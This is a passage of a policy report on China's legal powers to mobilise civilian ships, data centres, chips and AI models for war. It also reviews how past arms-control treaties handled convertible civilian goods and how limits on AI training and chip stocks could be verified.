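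China maintains that every major power makes such preparations. Global Times' *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in a Party-run newspaper, compares the law with the US Defense Production Act and faults Western critics for calling only China's version militarisation. It also argues that having the legal power to mobilise is different from deciding to use it. The comparison with the US act is fair for priority orders, but that act does not let officials keep a company's property. OSW partly agrees with the editorial about China's intentions. It finds no grounds to link the revision to a specific near-term attack, but sees it as part of long-term preparation for a possible conflict with the United States.

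### Ferries built for tanks

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of developing its economy and armed forces together, so that each can use the other's technology, people and infrastructure. Civilian ferries are among the clearest examples. China has relatively few military transport ships, which limits how many troops and vehicles it could land on Taiwan. But it also has a growing fleet of civilian roll-on/roll-off ships, which lorries can drive straight onto, as can tanks if the ramps and decks are strong enough.

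China's mobilisation law requires some civilian projects and products to be designed to meet defence requirements. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, works with the military and other ministries on a catalogue of these projects and products. The military states what it needs from each, and civilian officials must consult it before they approve a project or a final design. Builders use military standards only where civilian ones are not good enough. Private investors in these projects receive government support.

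In 2015 the Chinese government approved technical standards to make new civilian ships, including roll-on/roll-off ships and container ships, usable by the military. Chinese forces have since practised with commercial ferries. In one exercise, a ferry with a modified stern ramp launched amphibious vehicles directly into the sea, which would be useful to an invading army without a working port.

Building a stronger ramp into a new ship adds little to its price, while refitting an old ship takes time in a shipyard. Crews and soldiers then learn from the exercises what still goes wrong. By the time a war starts, the slow parts of the conversion are done, and the government mainly has to call in the ships.

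### Data centres and the national computing network

A data centre built on the same principle would have at least one hall ready to be sealed off for secret work. China could require this through the NDRC, which helps to draw up the catalogue, has a new mobilisation department and leads the planning of the country's data centres. But the law does not list the catalogue's contents, and there is no public evidence that Chinese companies build ordinary data centres to military standards.

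Chinese experts expect the law to cover computing. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, a military newspaper's interview with two professors (Tong, 2026), Li Weihai of the China University of Political Science and Law says the revision extends mobilisation to data, network protection and the scheduling of computing power. Xu Kui of the National Defence University counts AI among the "emerging fields" in which the law directs the state to develop mobilisation forces. Lawmakers added that clause within four months of the April draft. The general provisions mention data and "advanced technologies" but not computing power, so Li's remark is an interpretation.

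The scheduling Li describes would depend on a network that China is building mainly for economic reasons. In 2022 the government designated eight national computing hubs, several in western regions with cheap land and power, to serve users in the crowded east. It wants to link data centres so that a company in Shanghai can run a job in Guizhou, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The national plan for 2026 to 2030, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), devotes a chapter to the supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

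In a war, such a network could help officials find free chips and move civilian work away from the sites they wanted to use. It could also spread copies of a model over several regions, so that one missile would not stop them all. It would be much less useful for training a large model, because the chips would be too far apart. Software written for Nvidia chips needs changes before it will run on Huawei's, so a job cannot always move to whichever site is free. The military would also need to add its own protection before using a network open to thousands of companies for secret work.

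China's legal powers would therefore save less time than they might seem to. In the earlier hypothetical nine-month conversion, commandeering the data centre on the first day would save only the month spent on the contract. Completing access and accreditation in peacetime, as with the ferries, would save more. How China's military approves commercial sites for secret work, and how long that takes, is not public.

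### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

The best public evidence on models comes from the Chinese military's purchasing notices. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards in a study published in September 2025. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the military was buying from both its traditional state-owned contractors and newer vendors.

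*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a later paper by McFaul and Bresnick from the same centre, examines what the military wanted, using thousands of AI-related documents from three years. In some, the military asks for civilian products by name, such as DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and iFlytek algorithms. In others, it asks for systems built on language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other commercial developers. Between 2023 and 2026, it made hundreds of requests for advanced AI hardware designed in the United States.

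| Date | What the military unit wanted | Model or chip named |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer | Nvidia V100 or A100 |
| March 2025 | A practice network for cyber operations, with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek |
| May 2025 | 16 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | Nvidia H100, to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B |
| July 2025 | A server for simulations | Nvidia H20 |
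| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |

Two other requests were to use DeepSeek, one to help command a group of unmanned vehicles and the other for propaganda and "psychological attack". Qwen is Alibaba's family of models. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, while the H100 is banned from sale to China.

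The amounts in the table are small. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, and ten million core hours is about what 18 servers with 64 processor cores each provide in a year. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, notes that many requests involve small sums and short deadlines, and infers that the military wants to find out quickly and cheaply what works. He also suggests that the military may want AI to help with decisions because Chinese strategists distrust their own inexperienced officers.

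These documents have serious limits as evidence. A request shows that a unit wanted something, not that the unit received it or that it worked. The most secret purchases presumably never appear in public notices. McFaul and Bresnick say that they cannot tell from their data how widely the military uses US chips, and that many of the notices require domestic technology. They do not count how often each model or chip appears, though Bresnick reports that DeepSeek appears repeatedly. Both researchers favour tighter export controls, and they published the April findings when Congress was about to discuss them.

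Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on US chips because of the security risk. Some units have requested them anyway, but the rules on domestic technology suggest that the leadership shares his view of the risk.

None of these purchases needed a mobilisation law. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many models, so a military unit can download one and pay a contractor to adapt it without the developer's consent or knowledge.

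### How well fusion works

McFaul and Bresnick wrote in 2025 that military-civil fusion had become "a reality" rather than an aspiration. The China specialists Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai had argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that the policy was still more an ambition than an achievement, and that Americans often exaggerated how far it had gone.

The contract awards are newer than that criticism and show that commercial technology does reach the military, but most of this looks like ordinary purchasing, which the Pentagon does too. Redirecting large parts of the technology industry within weeks would be a harder test of the state's power, and China has not tried that with computing. Hoffman, drawing on a Chinese commentary, leaves open whether the state could sustain mobilisation in a high-technology war without causing economic and social crises.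 Taking chips from payment systems or delivery companies would hurt the economy that has to support the war.

### How many chips China has

Nobody publishes a reliable count of China's AI chips. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which together will have less than 1% of the computing capacity that its US competitors will produce. Chinese companies also have older Huawei chips, Nvidia chips bought legally, and smuggled chips.

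As a very rough estimate, if these other sources add one to two million usable chips, China would have about 1.75 to 2.75 million by the end of 2026. If each has half the computing power of an H100 on average, together they would equal roughly 0.9 to 1.4 million H100s, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. American companies are still far ahead. By Bresnick's figures, their output in 2026 alone is equivalent to at least 75 million of Huawei's newest chips.

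Export controls have limited China's stock of AI chips. They restrict its purchases of the best chips and the machines that make them, so Chinese factories use older tools and an inefficient process. But some buyers evade the controls, and the United States has relaxed some of them. In December 2025 it made it possible to license sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip than the H20. As of June 2026 the Chinese government had not approved imports. It had told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and had reportedly told AI developers to run their models on Chinese chips. It was considering reserving any H200s it let in for advanced research.

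That division suits a country preparing for a possible embargo, because the models in daily use would run on chips that China can replace, even if the replacements are slower. Training is more vulnerable because ByteDance and Alibaba train models on US chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese officials cannot requisition anything and the host government could cut off access in a war.

Chip supply would barely limit China's wartime use of the models it already has. On the same assumption that each chip equals half an H100, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 375,000 H100s. That is about 800 times the base estimate of the computing that the Pentagon's Maven system used on its busiest day of the Iran war, and 13 times the most pessimistic estimate. The shortage would limit China more when it tried to train better models, especially if the military and the leading developers wanted the same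 large clusters.

The research group Epoch AI put China's share of the world's advanced AI computing clusters at about 15% in May 2025, compared with almost three-quarters for the United States. At those shares, if the Chinese government commandeered every cluster in the country, it would have only as much computing power as the US government could get from about a fifth of American capacity. The US government would also start with stronger models, if their owners agreed to provide them or a court forced them to. But the Chinese government could take most of what it wanted without waiting for owners to agree or a court to rule, and any treaty on military AI would have to allow for that difference.

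## How earlier treaties dealt with civilian goods that could be converted

States have tried several times to limit weapons that an opponent could make from civilian goods. Four agreements between 1919 and 2015 dealt with merchant ships, aircraft, chemical plants and uranium enrichment. Each left some civilian use legal, so each needed a way to prevent its conversion to military use.

### Merchant ships: the Washington Naval Treaty

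On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty that capped their battleships and aircraft carriers. It took effect in August 1923, when they deposited their ratifications, according to the official text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Such a cap gives navies a reason to have fast merchant ships built and arm them later. Article XIV therefore banned peacetime preparations to install weapons in merchant ships to convert them into warships, except that owners could stiffen decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches (152 mm). Guns of that size could arm a patrol ship but were too weak to fight a battleship, so these conversions would barely affect the balance between the main fleets.

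The treaty did not provide for inspectors. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains that governments could rely on their own intelligence services because warships had large guns, heavy armour and advanced engines that merchant ships lacked. Warships also took years to build, often in plain sight. Article XIV must have been harder to check than the tonnage limits, because an observer outside a liner cannot see how thick its deck beams are.

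Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. In August 1939 Britain began taking over liners and fitting them with 6-inch guns, the largest for which Article XIV had allowed decks to be stiffened in peacetime. One of these liners, the *Rawalpindi*, was on patrol by October, and two German battleships sank it in November. Also in 1939, Japanese yards laid down two liners that the navy had subsidised and helped to design so that it could turn them into aircraft carriers, a kind of preparation that Article XIV had banned. They entered service as the *Junyo* and *Hiyo* in 1942. The ban seems to have delayed such conversions while it lasted, but it could not stop a state that was willing to wait for the treaty to expire.

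### Aircraft: the Versailles restrictions on Germany

The Treaty of Versailles in 1919 banned Germany from having an air force. The Allies also stopped Germany from building any aircraft for a time. When they let production resume in 1922, they issued rules to distinguish civil aircraft from military ones. An aircraft counted as military if, among other things, it could fly faster than about 170 km/h, climb above 4,000 metres or carry more than 600 kg.

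British aircraft flying to Germany faced a looser test. A government answer in the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1923) defined a civil machine as one "designed for commercial use only, and not of a military type". The German rules were easier to enforce because an inspector could measure an aircraft's speed but not what its designer intended. They also held back ordinary German aviation, which gave the German government a respectable reason to complain.

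*Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018), an article in the CIA's journal, reports that Germany argued it should not lose the benefits of aircraft for mail, advertising and sport, and that the Allies relaxed some limits. In April 1926 Germany was also pressing the case for letting former air force officers work in commercial aviation, according to Reuters' *An Air-Service Question*. An agreement in Paris that year let Germany build high-performance aircraft for air shows and speed records. The German military secretly tested aircraft based on those designs.

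Inspectors made more than 800 inspections in six weeks in the autumn of 1924, Gordon reports, but the sites had often been warned. A liaison office in the German Defence Ministry obstructed them wherever it could. Inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery meant for war, but many machines could do both, according to a historian cited in Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix. Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. Inspectors had to keep returning to check that factories had not switched to military production.

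Inspectors could not reach some of the most important work. Under secret 1922 agreements with the Soviet Union, Germany set up a centre at Lipetsk, in Russia, to train pilots and test aircraft. At home, the Defence Ministry placed 120 former military pilots in the state airline, Lufthansa, or in "advertising squadrons". New pilots started at a commercial flying school and then went to Lipetsk for military training.

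The Allies withdrew the inspectors in January 1927. The inspectors' final report concluded that Germany had never intended to disarm, but London and Paris did little about it. The Heinkel He 111 later entered service as an airliner for ten passengers, with a smoking lounge where the military version had its bomb bay. The military version went into mass production soon after Germany announced its air force in March 1935.

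Civil aviation preserved pilots and designers as well as providing aircraft. The 1922 rules limited what German aircraft could do, but people trained on slow aircraft could learn to fly fast ones. The secrecy also left other governments unable to judge Germany's strength once it stopped hiding its air force. Gordon finds that Britain went from underestimating the German air force to overestimating it within months, partly because the Germans had painted transport aircraft to look as if they had bomb bays.

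### Chemicals: a ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993 and took effect in 1997, could not ban chemicals by name alone because some also have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and is one step away from mustard gas. The Convention therefore treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. An ink company can keep ten tonnes of thiodiglycol to make ink, but an army that holds the same amount with no permitted purpose for it has a chemical weapon, even if it has never filled a shell. The Convention also bans military preparations to use chemical weapons.

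Inspectors can't see what a chemical is intended for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention adds three lists of chemicals to its ban. The first contains chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin, and limits each country to one tonne of them in total. The second and third contain chemicals with more civilian uses. Countries must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals and allow inspections of them. The same applies to many large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Chlorine is on none of the lists (the appendix to *Dual Use Deception* wrongly puts it on the third), but using it as a weapon is still illegal because the ban depends on purpose.

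Inspectors have to enter chemical plants because they can learn little about the chemicals or equipment from outside. Sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless liquids, and much of the equipment in a chemical plant can make many different products. During the negotiations, governments worried that inspectors would see unrelated military secrets, while companies worried about trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe explain that under the compromise, called "managed access", inspectors may enter any site, but their hosts can lock documents in safes and cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies were already used to inspections by their own governments, and they helped write the procedures.

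Before the pandemic, inspectors made roughly 240 visits a year to the approximately 5,000 industrial plants open to inspection. At that rate, they would visit an average plant about once every 20 years, though they visit the riskiest plants more often. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but as far as is publicly known, no member ever has.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, in July 2023. The worst failure is Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its military programme and went on attacking people with sarin and chlorine. But there is no well-known case of a member building an arsenal in a declared commercial plant. Inspections may be part of the reason, though many countries had lost interest in chemical weapons anyway. The Convention also leaves much latent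 capacity in place, since it doesn't limit the size of a country's chemical industry.

### Enriched uranium: the one-year clock in the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year.

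Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share step by step, and the same machines can serve both purposes. Engineers measure their effort in separative work units. To divide a quantity *F* of uranium into a product *P* and waste *W* takes

*P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*) units, where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)),

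with the quantities in kilograms and *p*, *w* and *f* as their shares of uranium-235. Starting from natural uranium, and leaving 0.3% in the waste, each kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units. Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.67%, and leaving waste at the natural level, it takes only about 52. Nearly three-quarters of the work is therefore finished by the time uranium is fit for a power station.

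The deal let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years. It could keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to at most 3.67%. That gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its yardstick for a bomb, which means 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. Assume that each centrifuge does 0.9 units of work a year:

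- The permitted stock would yield about 6.7 kg of 90% uranium, for about 350 units of work.
- The remaining 21.1 kg would have to come from natural uranium, for about 4,070 units.
- The centrifuges together do 5,060 × 0.9, or about 4,550 units a year.
- Dividing 4,420 by 4,550 gives 0.97 years, or just under 12 months.

Changing the stock or the number of machines changes the answer considerably:

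| Centrifuges | Enriched uranium in stock | Time to enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 | None | about 14 months |
| 5,060 | 203 kg at 3.67% (the deal's limit) | just under 12 months |
| 5,060 | 840 kg at 3.67% | about 4 months |
| 10,000 | 840 kg at 3.67% | about 2 months |
| 5,060 | 49 kg at 60% | about 5 days |

The fourth row is close to Iran's position before the deal, when it was running about 10,000 centrifuges and had plenty of low-enriched uranium. All the rows leave out the time needed to reconnect the centrifuges for higher enrichment, which would matter most in the last row.

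A one-year breakout time is useful only if other states learn of a breakout early enough to act. IAEA inspectors monitored the enrichment plants, the stored centrifuges, and the workshops and mines that supplied the programme. This made it harder to equip a secret second plant, whose machines the one-year estimate would not have included.

The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits openly in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium at that level, enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. The United Nations restored its sanctions on Iran that September. Inspectors had given warning by reporting each of the main steps for years, but the deal failed because the governments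 could not agree on how to respond.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so civilian use alone cannot explain why some treaties succeed and others fail. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology matter more.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on how the objects look, whether the military and civilian versions develop along separate paths, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can be converted into the other. Fast conversion makes a technology less distinguishable because rivals have less time to notice it.

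Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is higher when the technology has more uses and each additional unit costs less. Ships are highly integrated. Nuclear technology is much less so, because it has only a few expensive uses in isolated places.

If military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating. If the technology is everywhere, closer monitoring exposes more secrets. An inspector who checks a drone factory for armed drones, for instance, might also learn how a country makes its reconnaissance drones, and where to bomb the factory in a war. A treaty has to reveal enough to catch cheats without revealing so much that honest members refuse to sign. The two features give four combinations:

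| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible with intelligence or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, satellites, recent drones |

Technologies can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

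Once spacecraft could meet and dock in orbit, a spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a full ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much information.

Of the four treaties, the Washington agreement and the Iran deal fit the theory best. Battleships were easy to recognise but shipyards contained many other secrets, and the naval powers relied on intelligence. Enrichment for a bomb looks like enrichment for a reactor, but inspecting the plants reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Iran accepted very intrusive inspections, but refused to discuss its missiles or anything else outside the nuclear programme.

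The Chemical Weapons Convention fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory less well. Chemical weapons had few military uses, but the chemical industry supplies almost every other industry. The theory could therefore predict either intrusive inspections or failure, depending on whether military or commercial secrets mattered more. Vaynman and Volpe settle this by looking at the negotiations, where governments persuaded an industry with relatively few valuable secrets left to accept inspections. They explain the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, partly by the greater secrecy of biotechnology companies. Both explanations are plausible, but they require knowing how the argument between governments and industry ended, which makes the theory less useful for predicting a new treaty.

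Versailles is a poor test because Germany had no choice about the inspections. It also raises a doubt about the researchers' view that military and civilian aircraft have been easy to tell apart for the whole period since 1903. That is right for fighters, but the He 111 suggests that it was much less true of bombers in the 1930s.

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases, and count 23 of those cases as strong support. They rated both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, so knowing how a negotiation ended may have influenced some ratings. They also leave out politics, which ended the Iran deal even though its inspections worked. The theory is therefore better at explaining which inspections states will accept than whether a treaty will last. For the dead zone, which they expect to include military AI, they suggest limiting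 how states use a technology instead of what they own. Other states can see the effects of an attack without inspections, but only after it has caused harm.

### Three ways to limit conversion

A ban on preparing for conversion, such as Article XIV of the Washington Naval Treaty, burdens civilians the least. A shipping company loses nothing by leaving out gun mounts. But the ban achieves little if conversion needs hardly any preparation, or if the preparation has a good commercial justification. Powerful engines and large fuel tanks, for example, make a liner attractive to passengers as well as to a navy. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids some of this difficulty by banning any military preparations to use chemical weapons, including those with no commercial justification, such as training troops to use gas.

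A cap on the civilian stock, or on what civilian goods can do, is easier to measure but burdens civilians more, so it is most likely to last where few civilians need what it restricts. Germany's airlines wanted the faster aircraft that the 1922 rules denied them, and that pressure helped to erode the rules. Iran could give up most of its enriched uranium with little effect on its electricity supply, because its only nuclear power station ran on Russian fuel.

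The Iran deal also used caps, but its negotiators started with a breakout time and worked out the caps from that. This approach gives negotiators more to bargain with. On the assumptions above, Iran could have had the same one-year breakout time with about 6,000 centrifuges and no enriched uranium, or with about 1,600 centrifuges and 840 kg of it. A country can therefore choose whether to keep more of its centrifuges or more of its enriched uranium.

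A breakout limit, however, needs more updating than the other two, because better equipment shortens the breakout time even if the number of machines stays the same. If each of Iran's 5,060 centrifuges had done five times as much work, the 12 months would have shrunk to a little over two months. The deal therefore also restricted research on newer centrifuges. A similar limit on AI chips would need frequent revision because chips improve much faster.

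## Verifying limits on AI when civilian chips can change use

As of early December 2026, the United States and China had no treaty limiting how many AI chips either country could own, how large a model it could train or what it could use models for. They had agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about serious incidents and, in general terms, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Under a binding limit, each side would need a way to verify that the other was complying, and inspectors would have to check the same chips that serve banks and hospitals.

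### The talks between Washington and Beijing

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that they had held a first session during trade consultations in the United States. Two days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both sides announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

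On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent gave both a broad version of the agreement, covering "any military decisions", and a narrow one, covering only "major military actions". Using a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile might break the broad version but not the narrow one.

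Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Outsiders could hardly check it, because an officer who studies each target before approving it may leave the same record as one who approves all targets without reviewing them.

None of this slows AI development. The dialogue is meant to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Public reports don't make clear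 whether the round of talks planned for November took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Four things a treaty could limit

A limit on training size caps the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Anyone who knows which chips ran, and for how long, can estimate the total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and ways to verify them. Four of the proposals would ban training above a set size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

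The lowest figure comes from a 2025 draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The hypothetical model used earlier to estimate training needs would exceed that limit sixfold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty that would require audits of the model and the developer's security when a threshold is crossed.

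Latent capacity weakens a training limit because a state can quickly switch chips from running models for customers to training new ones. A state could also improve a finished model with further training, which takes much less computing than starting again. MIRI's draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training.

A limit on capability would address the danger more directly. States might agree, for example, to release no model that helps novices make biological weapons. But a test measures only the version of the model submitted. Engineers can fine-tune the model afterwards or give it better tools, and a government could cheat by submitting a weaker version. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that nobody yet knows how to turn such aims into precise technical rules.

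A ban on military applications is the easiest limit to evade by conversion, because a model that summarises insurance claims can summarise intelligence reports with little change. Baker and colleagues suggest restricting the use of weapons data in training large models, but they accept that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

A cap on the number of chips would directly reduce latent military capacity. It would also harm the civilian economy the most, and a government could still put every permitted chip to military use.

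### How fast a country could break a training limit

The breakout time for a training limit is

T = C / (N × p × u) + preparation time,

where C is the number of operations the forbidden model needs, N the number of chips, p the operations each chip can do in a second, and u the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Take 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and assume that they achieve 40% of it. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations take 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

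| Operations needed | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁷ | 289 days | about 8 years |

Preparation includes moving customers off the chips, collecting data, and writing and testing the training software. A state starting from nothing might need months for this, but it could do nearly all of it while complying with the treaty, because collecting text is legal and small trial runs stay under the limit. The preparation time remaining when it decided to break out could then be close to zero. Engineers would still have to adapt the finished model for military use.

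A state that knew when inspectors were coming could easily fit a three-day run between monthly visits. If inspectors came on one random day each month, they would have about a one in ten chance of arriving during the run. They would probably catch a 29-day run, but governments would have little time to respond. If an inspector noticed something odd on day 10 and experts took five days to agree on what it meant, two weeks would be left to stop the run. The Iran nuclear deal aimed for a year of warning, and sanctions can take months to have any effect. Baker and colleagues also list cyber and military attacks among the possible responses, and a two-week deadline would make those more tempting.

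Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by capping the speed of each cluster as well as the size of each training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that do this, both with a training limit of 10²⁷ operations. *Keep the Future Human* caps a cluster at 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% use, a cluster at that cap would need 289 days to reach the training limit. *A Narrow Path* sets the cap ten times lower, so the same training run would take about eight years. MIRI's draft would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. These times hold only while the clusters stay separate, since ten of them working together would take a tenth as long.

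Breakout times also shrink as AI improves. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given capability every year, a 29-day breakout would fall to about a week after two years. Growing stocks of chips also shorten breakout times, as in the model of a two-country pause described at the start. Baker and colleagues conclude that rules of this kind probably cannot hold back a particular capability forever, but they see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

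A country could break out of the treaty openly or in secret. If it did so openly, it could use every chip on its territory. A country with the equivalent of a million H100s, which is within the rough estimate for China given earlier, could in theory perform 10²⁷ operations in 29 days. Linking chips in many cities for a single run would be slow and inefficient, so the run would take longer in practice, though probably still less than a year. Inspectors would know from the first day but could not stop it. The checks below mainly help against secret breakout, which can use only the chips that a government has hidden or misused without being noticed.

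### Finding the chips

Much of the research on these checks builds on a scheme from the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model). Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they are working on. Developers would keep records of each training run so that inspectors could later confirm that a snapshot came from a permitted run. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

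Inspectors would need to examine relatively few chips to detect a forbidden training run. If 1% of a country's registered chips took part and inspectors picked 300 at random, the chance that none of them held a forbidden snapshot would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If only 0.1% took part, inspectors would need about 3,000 chips for the same confidence. But the run might be over by the time they inspected, with its weights copied elsewhere, and the sample would not include chips that inspectors did not know existed.

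A chip register is meant to close that gap. It works best for new chips, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record most chips as they left. China would also have to let inspectors into its chip factories.

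Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. These are probably spread among many small owners, but a secret data centre containing a tenth of them could perform 10²⁵ operations in three days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that smuggled chips, unlike smuggled uranium, give off no radiation for border guards to detect.

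Satellites can look for the buildings instead. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, and missed every smaller one. The smaller group contained only four sites, and spy agencies may well do better. Still, cooling equipment gives a physical reason for the result, since it looks less and less unusual as a site shrinks. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the breakout formula:

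| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from above | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | a very large cooling plant | 3 days |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 days |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 289 days |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | about 8 years |

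The hardest sites to see are therefore also slow. This is less reassuring if a state disguises a site, for instance by putting it inside a factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

Under seven of the eight proposals, inspectors would also visit data centres. They could count chips, check seals and see whether anyone has rewired a hall, but they could learn little about what the chips did the week before. Hosts can also delay a visit, as German officials did in the 1920s, or refuse access to a hall that holds military secrets.

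### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can monitor them for forbidden work. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights. When chips run a finished model, the heavy traffic stays within small groups, and mostly short messages go in and out of each group. Inspectors could look for this difference using devices on the cables between chips.

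*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's traffic in a way that rival states could both trust. The design is still schematic and does not address undeclared computers. Newer training methods are also harder to identify from network traffic. A network monitor could easily mistake reinforcement learning for ordinary use, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, and much of the computing goes into running the model to produce those attempts.

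Records of training runs allow a more exact check. The developer declares its data, its code and a series of saved weights. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If the new weights match the saved ones, the record is probably true. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips do not always give identical results for the same calculation. A dishonest developer might also design false data that pass the test. The records contain a company's most valuable secrets, so the trusted computers need protection from everyone, including the inspectors.

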